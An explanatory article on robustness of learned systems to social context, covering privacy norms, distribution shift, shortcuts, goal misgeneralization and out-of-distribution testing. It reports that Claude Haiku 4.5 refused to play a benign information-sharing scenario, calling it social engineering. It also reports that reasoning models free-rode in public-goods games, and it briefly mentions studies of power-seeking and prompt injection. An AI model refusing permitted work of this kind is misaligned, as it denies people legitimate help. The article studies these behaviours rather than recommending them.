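# How well learned systems cope with varied, ambiguous and inconsistent social contexts

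## What does robustness to social context mean?

In machine learning, where systems learn from examples, robustness means that a system keeps performing well when conditions differ from those it learned under. Robustness to social context means that it does so when the differences lie in who is speaking, to whom, what came before, and whose customs apply. Suppose a buyer on an online marketplace is asked, "What's your home address?" If another shopper asks while the two compare laptops, the buyer should decline, even if that shopper works for a courier firm, because nobody in the chat is arranging a delivery. After checkout, the seller needs an address, so the buyer should give it to the retailer's delivery team. The buyer should still refuse an employee from the retailer's marketing team, who has no legitimate reason to ask.

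*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) uses these four cases to illustrate an account of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. On that account, whether a piece of information may pass from one person to another depends on the norms of the setting, including people's roles and the reason for the exchange, so nobody can tell from the information alone.

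Checking a mathematical proof is very different from judging a request in its social context. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, which he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that tests whether each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The Lean community certified it the next day, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Two independently written checking programs accepted the whole proof, one in 27 minutes 42 seconds and the other in 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026, *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证*). Their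 results did not depend on who had written the proof or for whom. People did have to settle whether the formal statement in the code matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody has written an equivalent formal statement of who may ask for an address.

### Language models, reasoning models and theory of mind

Claude is a language model, a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numerical connections) that first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. In doing so, it learns a broad range of patterns, including social ones. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, partly on worked examples and partly by rewarding the responses that people prefer.

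A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The training method, reinforcement learning, rewards the model when it succeeds. This suits mathematics and programming, where software can check a result and issue the reward automatically.

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend, and to use that understanding. The term goes back to a 1978 article by David Premack and Guy Woodruff about chimpanzees. A buyer uses theory of mind when wondering why a courier's employee wants an address in the middle of a chat about laptops.

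Ebead and colleagues had language models play both parties in conversations of this kind, with bank details and national identity numbers at stake as well as addresses. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took both roles, the holder of the information always withheld it from people with no relevant role and no reason to ask, and always gave it to the rightful recipient. It made mistakes in cases like the marketing team's, where a real process required the information but the wrong person wanted it. One holder who was waiting for a course refund gave a bank account number to a fellow student, although only the billing office needed it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4-Maverick made the same kind of mistake. None of the four was among the strongest models available when the study appeared, so the result is better evidence of how models can fail than of how serious the problem is now.

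### Four features of social tasks

The buyer's problem differs from the proof checker's in four ways: people leave relevant facts unsaid, they word the same meaning in many ways, their norms vary by group, and competent people disagree about the right answer.

It is easy to underestimate how much context people leave out. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions that users of Korean online forums had posted with a picture, some as brief as "How do I do this?", and paired each with a version that spelled out the missing context. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 48.0% on the originals and 57.6% on the rewrites, with the same pictures. Many of these questions are practical ones about games, plants or software, but people probably leave out context when asking about other subjects too.

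Models do meet some requirements that their prompts leave out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give the example of a developer who instructs a travel assistant to be friendly and personal but never mentions visas or bad weather. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 on three such tasks, and in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement almost without fail. The figure was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a weather warning, and social requirements are very often conditional in this way. A model could also meet an unstated requirement under one prompt and miss it under another.

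Part of the difficulty is that a missing fact is hard to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. An ambiguous request has competing readings, which a careful reader can find in its wording. An underspecified request states the problem clearly but omits something needed to solve it, and nothing in the text shows the omission. Research agents, which are language models that search for sources and write up an answer, mostly miss such omissions. In tests for *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), agents including GPT-5.4 with tools most often answered incomplete queries without indicating that anything was missing. When they did acknowledge the gap, they usually stated an assumption and continued without asking the user.

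Similarity of wording is also a poor guide to similarity of meaning. "Where should this go?" and "Need a street and number to finish up" can both be requests for an address, but swapping "billing office" for "fellow student" in an otherwise identical message reverses the right answer. Lean code also allows many ways of writing the same thing, but fixed rules determine what each expression means.

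Norms differ between settings, roles and cultures. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, note that loud speech is welcome outdoors but rude in a cinema, and that a joke about one's own family may offend when it is about a friend's. Smiling at strangers is warm in one society and rude or flirtatious in another. Leibo and colleagues argue that many of these norms are as arbitrary as the word "dog", so a learner cannot derive them from general principles and has to pick them up from the group. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), by much the same team, had already applied the point to AI, observing that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service representative should behave differently.

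Even within one group, competent people disagree. Yang and colleagues found no fixed list of requirements for any of their tasks because developers have different priorities, so they kept a requirement if just one of three annotators thought it important. Test designers often remove contested items instead. Choi and colleagues, for example, screened out questions that were overly subjective or impossible to verify. This makes scoring possible, but a good score on such a test is no evidence about how a model handles disagreement.

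### Training distribution and distribution shift

A system's training distribution is the range and frequency of situations represented in the data it learned from. Let x be an input, such as a message with whatever accompanies it, and y the right response. A distribution P gives the probability of each pair (x, y). If f is the system, and the loss is a number for how bad a response is (in the simplest case 0 for right and 1 for wrong), then the expected error of f under P is

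R_P(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)],

where E is the average over pairs (x, y) from P. Developers cannot compute this quantity, because nobody has all of P. As Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) set out in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, standard training lowers the average loss over a finite set of examples instead, and with enough examples from P that average approaches R_P(f). The reasoning covers P and nothing else. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a system learned from and those it now meets. If the new situations follow another distribution, Q, then R_Q(f) can be much larger than R_P(f) although nothing about f has changed.

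Suppose a customer-service system makes errors on 1% of formal messages and 40% of messages in slang, and that its training messages were 95% formal and 5% slang. Its expected error on that mix is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 3%. The company then opens the service to teenagers, and half of the messages arrive in slang. With the same error rates for each style, the expected error rises to 0.50 × 0.01 + 0.50 × 0.40, or 20.5%.

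To see what kind of change this was, split the distribution into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x).

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each response is to be right for a given input. The teenagers changed only P(x), since a refund request in slang should get the same answer as one in formal prose. A change in P(x) alone is called covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable).

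Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same input has a different right answer. Suppose a system labels photographs of street encounters, and one shows someone smiling at a stranger. The label "friendly" may be right in the society that supplied the training photographs but wrong in another, where people read the smile as flirtation. Training on more photographs from the first society will only make the system more confident in a label that is wrong in the second.

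Terminology varies. Tamang and colleagues also count the arrival of new categories as concept shift, such as when a classifier that has learned only cats and dogs is shown a fox. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds label shift, in which the proportions of the answers change but the typical inputs for each answer stay the same. A more serious problem is that the usual definition of concept shift fails when the old and new inputs do not overlap, as Chen and Xia show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026). An input that could never have occurred in training has no earlier right answer to compare with the present one. They propose a measure that first matches old inputs to new ones. This gap in the definition matters in practice because social life fairly often produces unprecedented situations.

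Which kind of shift a social change causes also depends on what x contains. If x is only the words "What's your home address?", then moving from the laptop chat to the delivery desk is concept shift, because the same input has a different right answer. If x also includes the asker's role and the stage of the purchase, the move is covariate shift, because the right answer to each full description stays the same while the frequencies of the descriptions change. Leaving out a relevant fact can therefore turn covariate shift into concept shift, which is the harder problem, and supplying the fact can reverse this. Supplying more facts does not resolve disagreement in the same way. When competent people respond differently to the same full description, P(y|x) spreads over several answers, and any single answer will be wrong according to some of them.

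### Two demands

A robust system should give the same answer when only the presentation changes, not the meaning, and should change its answer in the expected direction when a relevant fact about the situation changes. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel, 2026) calls the first property surface invariance, the second world responsiveness, and the two together selective robustness. CheckList, a method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) described in *Beyond Accuracy*, had earlier used one type of test for answers that should stay the same and another for answers that should change.

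*One Word, Different Action* (2026), a study of robots that follow verbal instructions, puts the pair into symbols. Let a\*(x, s) be the correct action for instruction x in physical state s. Let x⁺ be a rewording that preserves the task and x⁻ a change that alters what the robot must do. Then

a\*(x, s) = a\*(x⁺, s) and a\*(x, s) ≠ a\*(x⁻, s).

A system that gives the same answer, c, to every input has perfect surface invariance, because its answers to x and x⁺ match, but no world responsiveness, because its answers to x and x⁻ match too. On the marketplace, a system that always refuses to disclose the address handles three of the four cases correctly, but the delivery team never gets the address, so no parcels arrive. Such a system can still look excellent when judged by expected error. If one request in a hundred comes from the delivery team, always refusing is right 99% of the time.

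Claude Haiku 4.5 did something close to this when it declined to play the characters in scenarios from Ebead and colleagues, including one in which a university worker legitimately needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. It described the setup as a social engineering attack, meaning an attempt to trick someone into giving up information. The researchers report this separately from their main results, which is reasonable because refusing to take part in a simulation differs from withholding information within it.

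A system can also fail in the reverse way, by responding to the formatting as well as the situation. Greiche and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, to act as a hospital's supply manager and decide whether to transfer emergency stock to another hospital. In one version of the scenario, the hospitals shared a regional supply arrangement; in the other, each had its own. Once the prompt explained how the arrangement bore on the decision, both models transferred more under the shared arrangement, as expected. But in one condition with separate arrangements, Terra's probability of transferring was 89.9% under one prose version of the prompt and at most 0.9% under three other versions written to have the same meaning. The study used a single scenario and two models from one family, and no independent raters confirmed that the four versions were equivalent. Their absence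 matters because tone and emphasis can carry social information, and people may disagree about whether a rewording preserves the meaning.

World responsiveness, as defined here, specifies only the direction in which behavior should change, not the size of the change. A model that always transferred stock under the shared arrangement and never otherwise would meet the definition, even if human managers changed their behavior only moderately between the two.

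### Deliberate attacks

A large part of the research on robustness concerns deliberate attacks, in which an adversary chooses the input in order to make a model fail. The quantity of interest there is the worst case,

E[max loss(f(x + δ), y)],

where the maximum runs over every change δ that the adversary may make, for instance alterations to an image too slight for a person to see. Robustness to social context concerns inputs that people produce for their own purposes, usually with no thought of how the model works. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) likewise treats adversarial and natural robustness as separate branches. Success at one need not bring success at the other: according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), natural data vary in ways that small, bounded changes cannot capture.

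Robustness to social context and robustness to attacks share a mechanism. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that neural networks of the time were both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too indifferent to relevant ones, and that attackers could exploit either fault. The border between the two subjects is also not always sharp. In the privacy conversations, the askers who had no right to the information had instructions to extract it, but they did so through ordinary talk, using pretexts and appeals to the other party's needs. People who deceive in that way are part of the social world that a system has to cope with. An input optimised against one model, such as a meaningless string of characters that disables its refusals, belongs to the study of attacks.

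## Why does success on narrow tasks fail to carry over?

A system with a high test score can still fail on ordinary social inputs, even when no one is attacking it. The score reveals little about how the system reached its answers. Developers usually train a system on a random part of their data and test it on the rest. Both parts come from the same distribution, so a rule that works only on that distribution will still score well.

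Researchers have described several ways in which training produces a rule that works on a narrow task but fails elsewhere. Shortcut learning, underspecification and goal misgeneralization became known through image classifiers, medical software and video games. Another, omitted context, probably matters most for social tasks, because people leave so much unsaid.

### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but does not reliably do so elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the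 shapes it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions. The training data could not have corrected this, since shape, position and even the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the two groups.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

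Some tests of theory of mind contain shortcuts too. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to propose rules that would answer a data set's questions without reasoning about minds. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, and they checked separately for giveaway wording. Four of eight popular data sets had shortcuts. The worst was Hi-ToM, which has questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A rule that simply states where the object was when the first person named left the scene scores 95% overall and 99% on the most deeply nested questions.

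Zhong and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the correct answers from ExploreToM, another of the four. Its score on unseen ExploreToM questions rose from 62.0% to 95.8%, while its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 34.2%. This suggests that most of what the model learned was specific to ExploreToM. The fall is weak evidence that the model became worse at theory of mind, because Hi-ToM has its own shortcut.

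### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same error on held-out data. These models' errors can still differ widely on data from a new distribution.

In the marketplace example, if every address request in the training data came either from another shopper before checkout or from the delivery team after it, "disclose after checkout" and "disclose to the delivery team" would both fit the data perfectly. The two rules give different answers when a marketing employee asks after checkout, but no held-out example includes such a person. Which rule the system learns may depend on the random initial strengths of its connections.

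D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained the same system repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed. Accuracy on held-out data barely changed, but performance on tests of specific weaknesses varied between the trained copies.

This variation between copies distinguishes underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution. For example, some photographs of skin lesions include ink that doctors drew around the spots they thought were cancerous. A model that ignored the ink would score worse on such photographs, so every well-trained copy should use it and become less accurate when it is absent. With underspecification, some copies may be sound, but the usual test cannot identify them.

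A recent experiment offers a loose parallel. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions. One copy imitated worked solutions from a stronger model, and the other learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers. The imitation copy averaged 49.8% on four mathematics benchmarks and the reinforcement learning copy averaged 53.8%, so a developer who looked only at mathematics would have seen little difference between them. On four other tests, which covered conversation, instruction following, factual errors and common sense about time, the imitation copy averaged 21.1% and the reinforcement learning copy 53.2%, compared with 45.7% for the original model. The parallel is loose because the copies differed in training method, which developers can control,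 and not just in a random seed.

### Goal misgeneralization

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

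Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skill under new conditions but acts as though it were pursuing a different reward from the one it trained on. Two conditions are necessary. Training must be varied enough to produce a general skill, and some substitute goal must coincide with the intended one during training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels broke this coincidence often enough to make the agent much better at pursuing the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. In both cases the researchers knew which coincidence to break, but the coincidences in a large collection of human conversations are much harder to list.

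Sometimes the training data do not settle which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, which is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour.

The closest recent parallels in social settings come from economic games. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone, and a free-rider benefits without paying. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found almost no free-riding among ordinary language models but substantially more among reasoning models, whose total payoffs were lower. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 cooperated less and punished norm-breakers less. These models had the skill to analyze the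 game and used it for individual gain. But neither study strictly tests goal misgeneralization, because neither trained its models to cooperate. Whether self-interest is an error here also depends on the player's instructions in the prompt.

### Omitted context

Sometimes the information that would settle the answer is missing from the input altogether. Let c be the social context missing from a text x: who is speaking, to whom, and what happened before. For a system that sees only the text, the probability that y is the right response is an average over the possible contexts:

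P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|x, c) P(c|x).

P(y|x, c) is how likely y is to be right for these words in this context, and P(c|x) is how often these words come from this context. Let Q again be the distribution in use, and suppose that the words mean the same in each context as they did in training, so that Q(y|x, c) = P(y|x, c). Subtracting one average from the other gives

Q(y|x) − P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|x, c) [Q(c|x) − P(c|x)].

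A change in the mix of contexts can therefore change the best answer to a text, even if the wording and the norms stay the same. In this way, a missing fact turns covariate shift into concept shift. If the right answer is the same in every context, as it is for a program that checks proofs, the sum is zero and the mix does not matter.

Suppose a system has to decide whether "Fine, do what you like" expresses consent. In context A, friends are planning an evening, and the sentence means consent 90% of the time. In context B, a couple is in the middle of an argument, and it means consent 20% of the time. If 80% of the training examples come from A, then the probability of consent given the words alone is

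0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.76,

and the best rule is always to predict consent. If only 30% of cases in use come from A, the same rule is right

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.41

of the time. A system told the context would predict consent in A and no consent in B. It would be right 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 88% of the time in training and 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 83% in use.

| Rule | Training (80% A) | Use (30% A) |
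|---|---|---|
| Always predict consent | 76% | 41% |
| Always predict no consent | 24% | 59% |
| Use the context | 88% | 83% |

The best rule based on the words alone flips when the share of A falls below three-sevenths, or about 43%. Retraining on the new mix would raise accuracy from 41% to 59%, still 24 points below what is possible with the context. A larger model given only the same five words could not close that gap. Some error would remain even with the context, because people in the same situation mean different things by the sentence.

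Training feedback also loses context. Raters choose between pairs of responses, and the standard method combines everyone's choices into a single score for each response, ignoring who chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this score ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives, if data is unlimited and pairs are chosen at random. The count reflects how many people prefer a response but not how much it matters to them.

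Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from customers' ratings. Suppose 80% of the customers who rate it come from high-income families and each gains 1 unit of benefit from general advice, while each low-income student gains 10 units from hearing about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.20 × 10 = 2 units, compared with 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 for general advice. But raters prefer general advice in 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

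### A bound on what omitted context can cost

Developers rarely know which variables a model is missing, let alone how their frequency will change. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, derived a limit on the harm these omitted variables can cause. They include variables that were never in the text, such as a writer's intention, and information lost when the model converted the text into numbers.

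A developer with labeled examples from P and only unlabeled texts from Q can estimate the loss on Q by giving extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the new texts. Call this estimate L_visible, since it uses only what the model can see, and let L_Q be the true loss. The bound implies that

L_Q ≤ L_visible + ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν.

σ is the typical error in predicting the loss from visible information, and ν grows as the visible features of the old and new texts diverge. The developer can estimate both from data. C_Y measures how much of the unpredicted loss the hidden variables would explain, C_D measures how much they add to the difference between P and Q, and ρ measures how closely these two effects are correlated. The developer can't compute these three without seeing the hidden variables and has to assume values, perhaps after hiding some known variables and measuring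 the effect.

In the consent example, we know every value. The words never change, so ν = 1. The other values are σ = 0.427, C_Y = 0.656, C_D = 1.25 and ρ = 1. Their product is 0.35, which equals the rise in the "always consent" rule's error from 24% to 59%.

The bound assumes that the expected loss for each full description, including hidden variables, stays the same between training and use, and that every combination of text and hidden variables that occurs in use was possible in training. The first assumption can fail in social life because people in another culture may read the same words in the same context differently, and the second can fail because some situations are new.

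Lin and colleagues tried the bound on GPT-4.1, using competition mathematics problems and two sets of altered versions. One set changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning needed. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both sets, especially the second. The bound reached the true scores once the assumed strength of the hidden variables, ρ × C_Y × C_D, was high enough. But the researchers raised the assumed strength until the bound matched scores they already knew, so this experiment does not show that a developer could have chosen the right value beforehand.

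Their other experiments trained models to minimize the worst case that the bound allows. The most social one used sentences that annotators had rated for how positive they sounded. The training sentences came from writers who meant to sound positive and the test sentences from writers who did not, but the model's input did not include the writers' intention. Training for the worst case beat the standard method up to an assumed strength of about 0.8, after which the gains shrank. For detecting hate speech, with training comments from Reddit and test comments from another site, Gab, the best assumed strength was only about 0.06. In a partly artificial test on Amazon reviews, the researchers deleted known features at random, and the advantage grew with the importance of the deleted features. All three experiments trained simple linear models, so they don't show whether the method would improve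 a large language model.

### Automatically checkable rewards

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that these rewards are often less noisy than human preferences but usually measure a narrow kind of quality. It concludes that subjective and context-dependent tasks still need human feedback. *RLPR* (2025) proposes replacing the program's score with one based on the probability the model gives to a reference answer, but someone still has to supply that answer.

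The consent example shows why this matters. Suppose developers reward a model for matching the labels in the training data, and the model answers "consent" with probability q. Its expected reward is

0.76q + 0.24(1 − q) = 0.24 + 0.52q,

which is highest at q = 1. Training therefore pushes the model toward always answering "consent", even though the words leave real doubt, and it earns nothing for asking what the speaker meant. The same pressure does no harm in arithmetic, where a sum has one right answer. A checker that sees only x and y cannot reward an answer for fitting c.

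### Do gains in mathematics and code reach social tasks?

Experiments have produced both outcomes. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on three theory-of-mind tests. The table gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
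| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7%, 54.7% | 82.2%, 79.2% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, two modes | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, two modes | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

Reasoning helped in every paired comparison on ToMBench and in none on ToMATO. Gong and colleagues conclude that advances in formal reasoning do not fully transfer to social reasoning, and that long deliberation can hurt performance. I would not rely on the HiToM results here.

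Zhong and colleagues had found that a rule with no reasoning about minds solves nearly all of HiToM, and a limit on output length may also have distorted the scores. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, where a model allowed it. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a cap would cut a response off. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which truncated answers and overthinking explain equally well. ToMATO is better evidence because Zhong and colleagues found no shortcuts in it, but the losses there were only 0.5 to 5.7 points.

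*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports the opposite result. De Haan and colleagues wrote new variations on classic theory-of-mind stories, with small changes that alter the right answer. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning on and 7 with it off. Every system they tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, scored zero on one pair of questions. They think reasoning made the models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new kind of social understanding, but 14 questions are too few to settle the matter.

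Developers train reasoning models on many things, so comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of mathematics and code. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used controlled training to isolate it in *Breaking Barriers*, training three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, from mathematics, code or knowledge-based reasoning. Gains carried over between mathematics and code, but not to legal, financial and medical questions. Across 18 existing models, accuracy rose by 2.87% on the kinds of task each had trained on and fell by 3.19% on others. Huan and colleagues got a more favorable result from reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, which raised their model's score on questions about a conversation from 10.0% to 28.2%. Some of that gain may reflect better-formed answers, because the starting model had not been trained as an assistant. Neither study tested theory of mind or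 social norms.

The type of social task may explain some of the conflict. In *TimeHC-RL* (2025), reinforcement learning worked better with slow reasoning for tracking beliefs and with quick answers for judging social situations. However, ToMBench was one of the tests on which quick answers worked better, and Gong and colleagues found the reverse on that test.

Training on social tasks does not reliably produce a general social skill. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model improved greatly on the theory-of-mind tests it trained on but not on others. Transfer from social tasks to mathematics is also uncertain. *MARO* (2026) found that practice in simulated social interaction raised mathematics scores, whereas *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) found that training on theory-of-mind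 questions had no effect on them.

Even in mathematics, models perform somewhat worse when a problem is presented in a social form. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrote mathematics problems in emotional language, such as a student's angry complaint about a grade, while keeping the numbers and relationships the same. Accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points across 18 reasoning models.

The strongest current models are still somewhat uneven across skills. *LUDIUS* (November 2026), which tested social intelligence in everyday interactions between people and robots, found that every model was less reliable at working out what another person knew or believed than at recalling past information. The gap was only 6.6% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 34.1% for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B.

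## How are systems tested outside their training conditions?

Exposing a shortcut requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses cases chosen to differ from the training distribution in a known way. A random held-out sample cannot expose the shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Some researchers keep whole groups, places or periods out of the training data. Others alter individual test items and check whether the answers change as they should, or plot many models' scores on shifted data against their scores on familiar data.

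### Held-out groups, places and periods

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets for tests of this kind. Each example has an input x, a right answer y and a domain d, which records where the example came from, such as a hospital, a country or a particular customer. If P_d is the distribution within domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the training data, the training distribution is

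P_train = Σ_d q_d P_d.

For some datasets, Koh and colleagues tested models only on domains absent from training, such as a hospital whose tissue slides were not in the training data, and reported average accuracy. For others, they tested models on the same domains used in training, measured accuracy separately for each, and reported the lowest, known as worst-group accuracy.

Worst-group accuracy matters because poor performance on a small group barely changes the average. If 2% of comments mention some minority, and a system's accuracy on those comments falls from 92% to 56%, its overall accuracy drops by only 0.02 × 36 = 0.72 points. CivilComments, a WILDS dataset, tests whether systems can identify toxic online comments and sorts the comments by the demographic groups they mention. A small language model of the time averaged 92.2% on it, but its worst-group accuracy was 56.0%. Another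 WILDS dataset tests whether systems can identify the sentiment of Amazon reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but for the tenth of reviewers with the lowest accuracy, it was 53.8% or lower.

A drop in accuracy can also mean that the new cases are harder. Koh and colleagues trained a model to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields and tested it on photographs of North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to pick out. They therefore trained a second model on both European and North American photographs and gave it the same test. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%. Since both took the same test, the 13.7-point difference comes from the training data. Social tests need the same precaution, because a model that does worse on Korean etiquette than on American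 etiquette may have faced harder questions about Korea.

The ten datasets can't be used to estimate how often a shift hurts performance, because Koh and colleagues chose them for their large performance drops. They left out several realistic shifts that made little difference, such as the shift to new users when classifying the sentiment of Yelp reviews.

A system's average accuracy can hide poor results on some groups. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compared fake news detectors. One averaged 88.65% accuracy but scored 97.37% on military stories and 75.00% on science. Two better detectors averaged 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracy on their worst subjects differed by 2.7 percentage points.

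Large language models are trained on so much text that testers have to decide what counts as new to them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which studied ways to correct faults in these models, held out new scenarios, domains or formats, depending on the fault. It used unseen games from the same collection for power-seeking, a different dataset for hallucination, and tasks in which the model acts as an agent for prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads). It also required the fault to have the same cause in the held-out test, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another.

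### Paired perturbations

Testing on held-out groups requires someone to label the new cases. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, often avoids this by checking the relation between two outputs, so neither needs a known right answer. For example, someone who doesn't know how many results a search engine should return can still check that adding a filter never increases the number.

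CheckList, the testing method from *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this idea to language software. A tester picks a capability, such as handling names or negation, and writes either a template or a rule for altering existing sentences. A program then uses this to generate hundreds of cases. In an invariance test, the alteration should not change the answer. In a directional test, it should change the answer in a particular direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. CheckList reports a failure rate for each capability. It also includes simple sentences with known answers, and Google's commercial sentiment analyzer failed 76.4% of one such set on negation.

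Almost the same perturbation can test whether a model's judgment stays the same when it should and whether it changes when it should. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before 2020, were trained to judge whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, and both were about 91% accurate. For example, replacing the name in both "Why isn't Hillary Clinton in jail?" and "Is Hillary Clinton going to go to jail?" should not affect the judgment, but replacing it in only one should make the questions different. BERT failed 11.8% of the tests that changed both names, and RoBERTa failed 9.4%. When only one name changed, they failed 35.1% and 30.1%. A test of invariance alone would have missed most of the problem, which was that the models gave too little weight to who the questions were about.

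In social tasks, testers have to think harder about which changes are irrelevant. One CheckList test replaces Cuba with Canada in a tweet that urges an airline to fly there, and the sentiment should stay the same. But changing the country in a question about how to greet a friend's parents may well change the right answer, so that change would belong in a directional test.

### Accuracy on the line

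A model can do better on shifted data just because it is better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate this from robustness. They took 204 models that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection, and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test against its accuracy on the familiar one. They then fitted a trend to the models with ordinary training. If β(a) is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with familiar accuracy a, then

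effective robustness of f = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_familiar(f)).

In their example, model A scores 80% on familiar data and 75% on shifted data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If the trend predicts scores of 67% for A and 79% for B on the shifted data, A's effective robustness is 75 − 67 = 8 points and B's is 76 − 79 = −3 points, even though B is more accurate on both tests.

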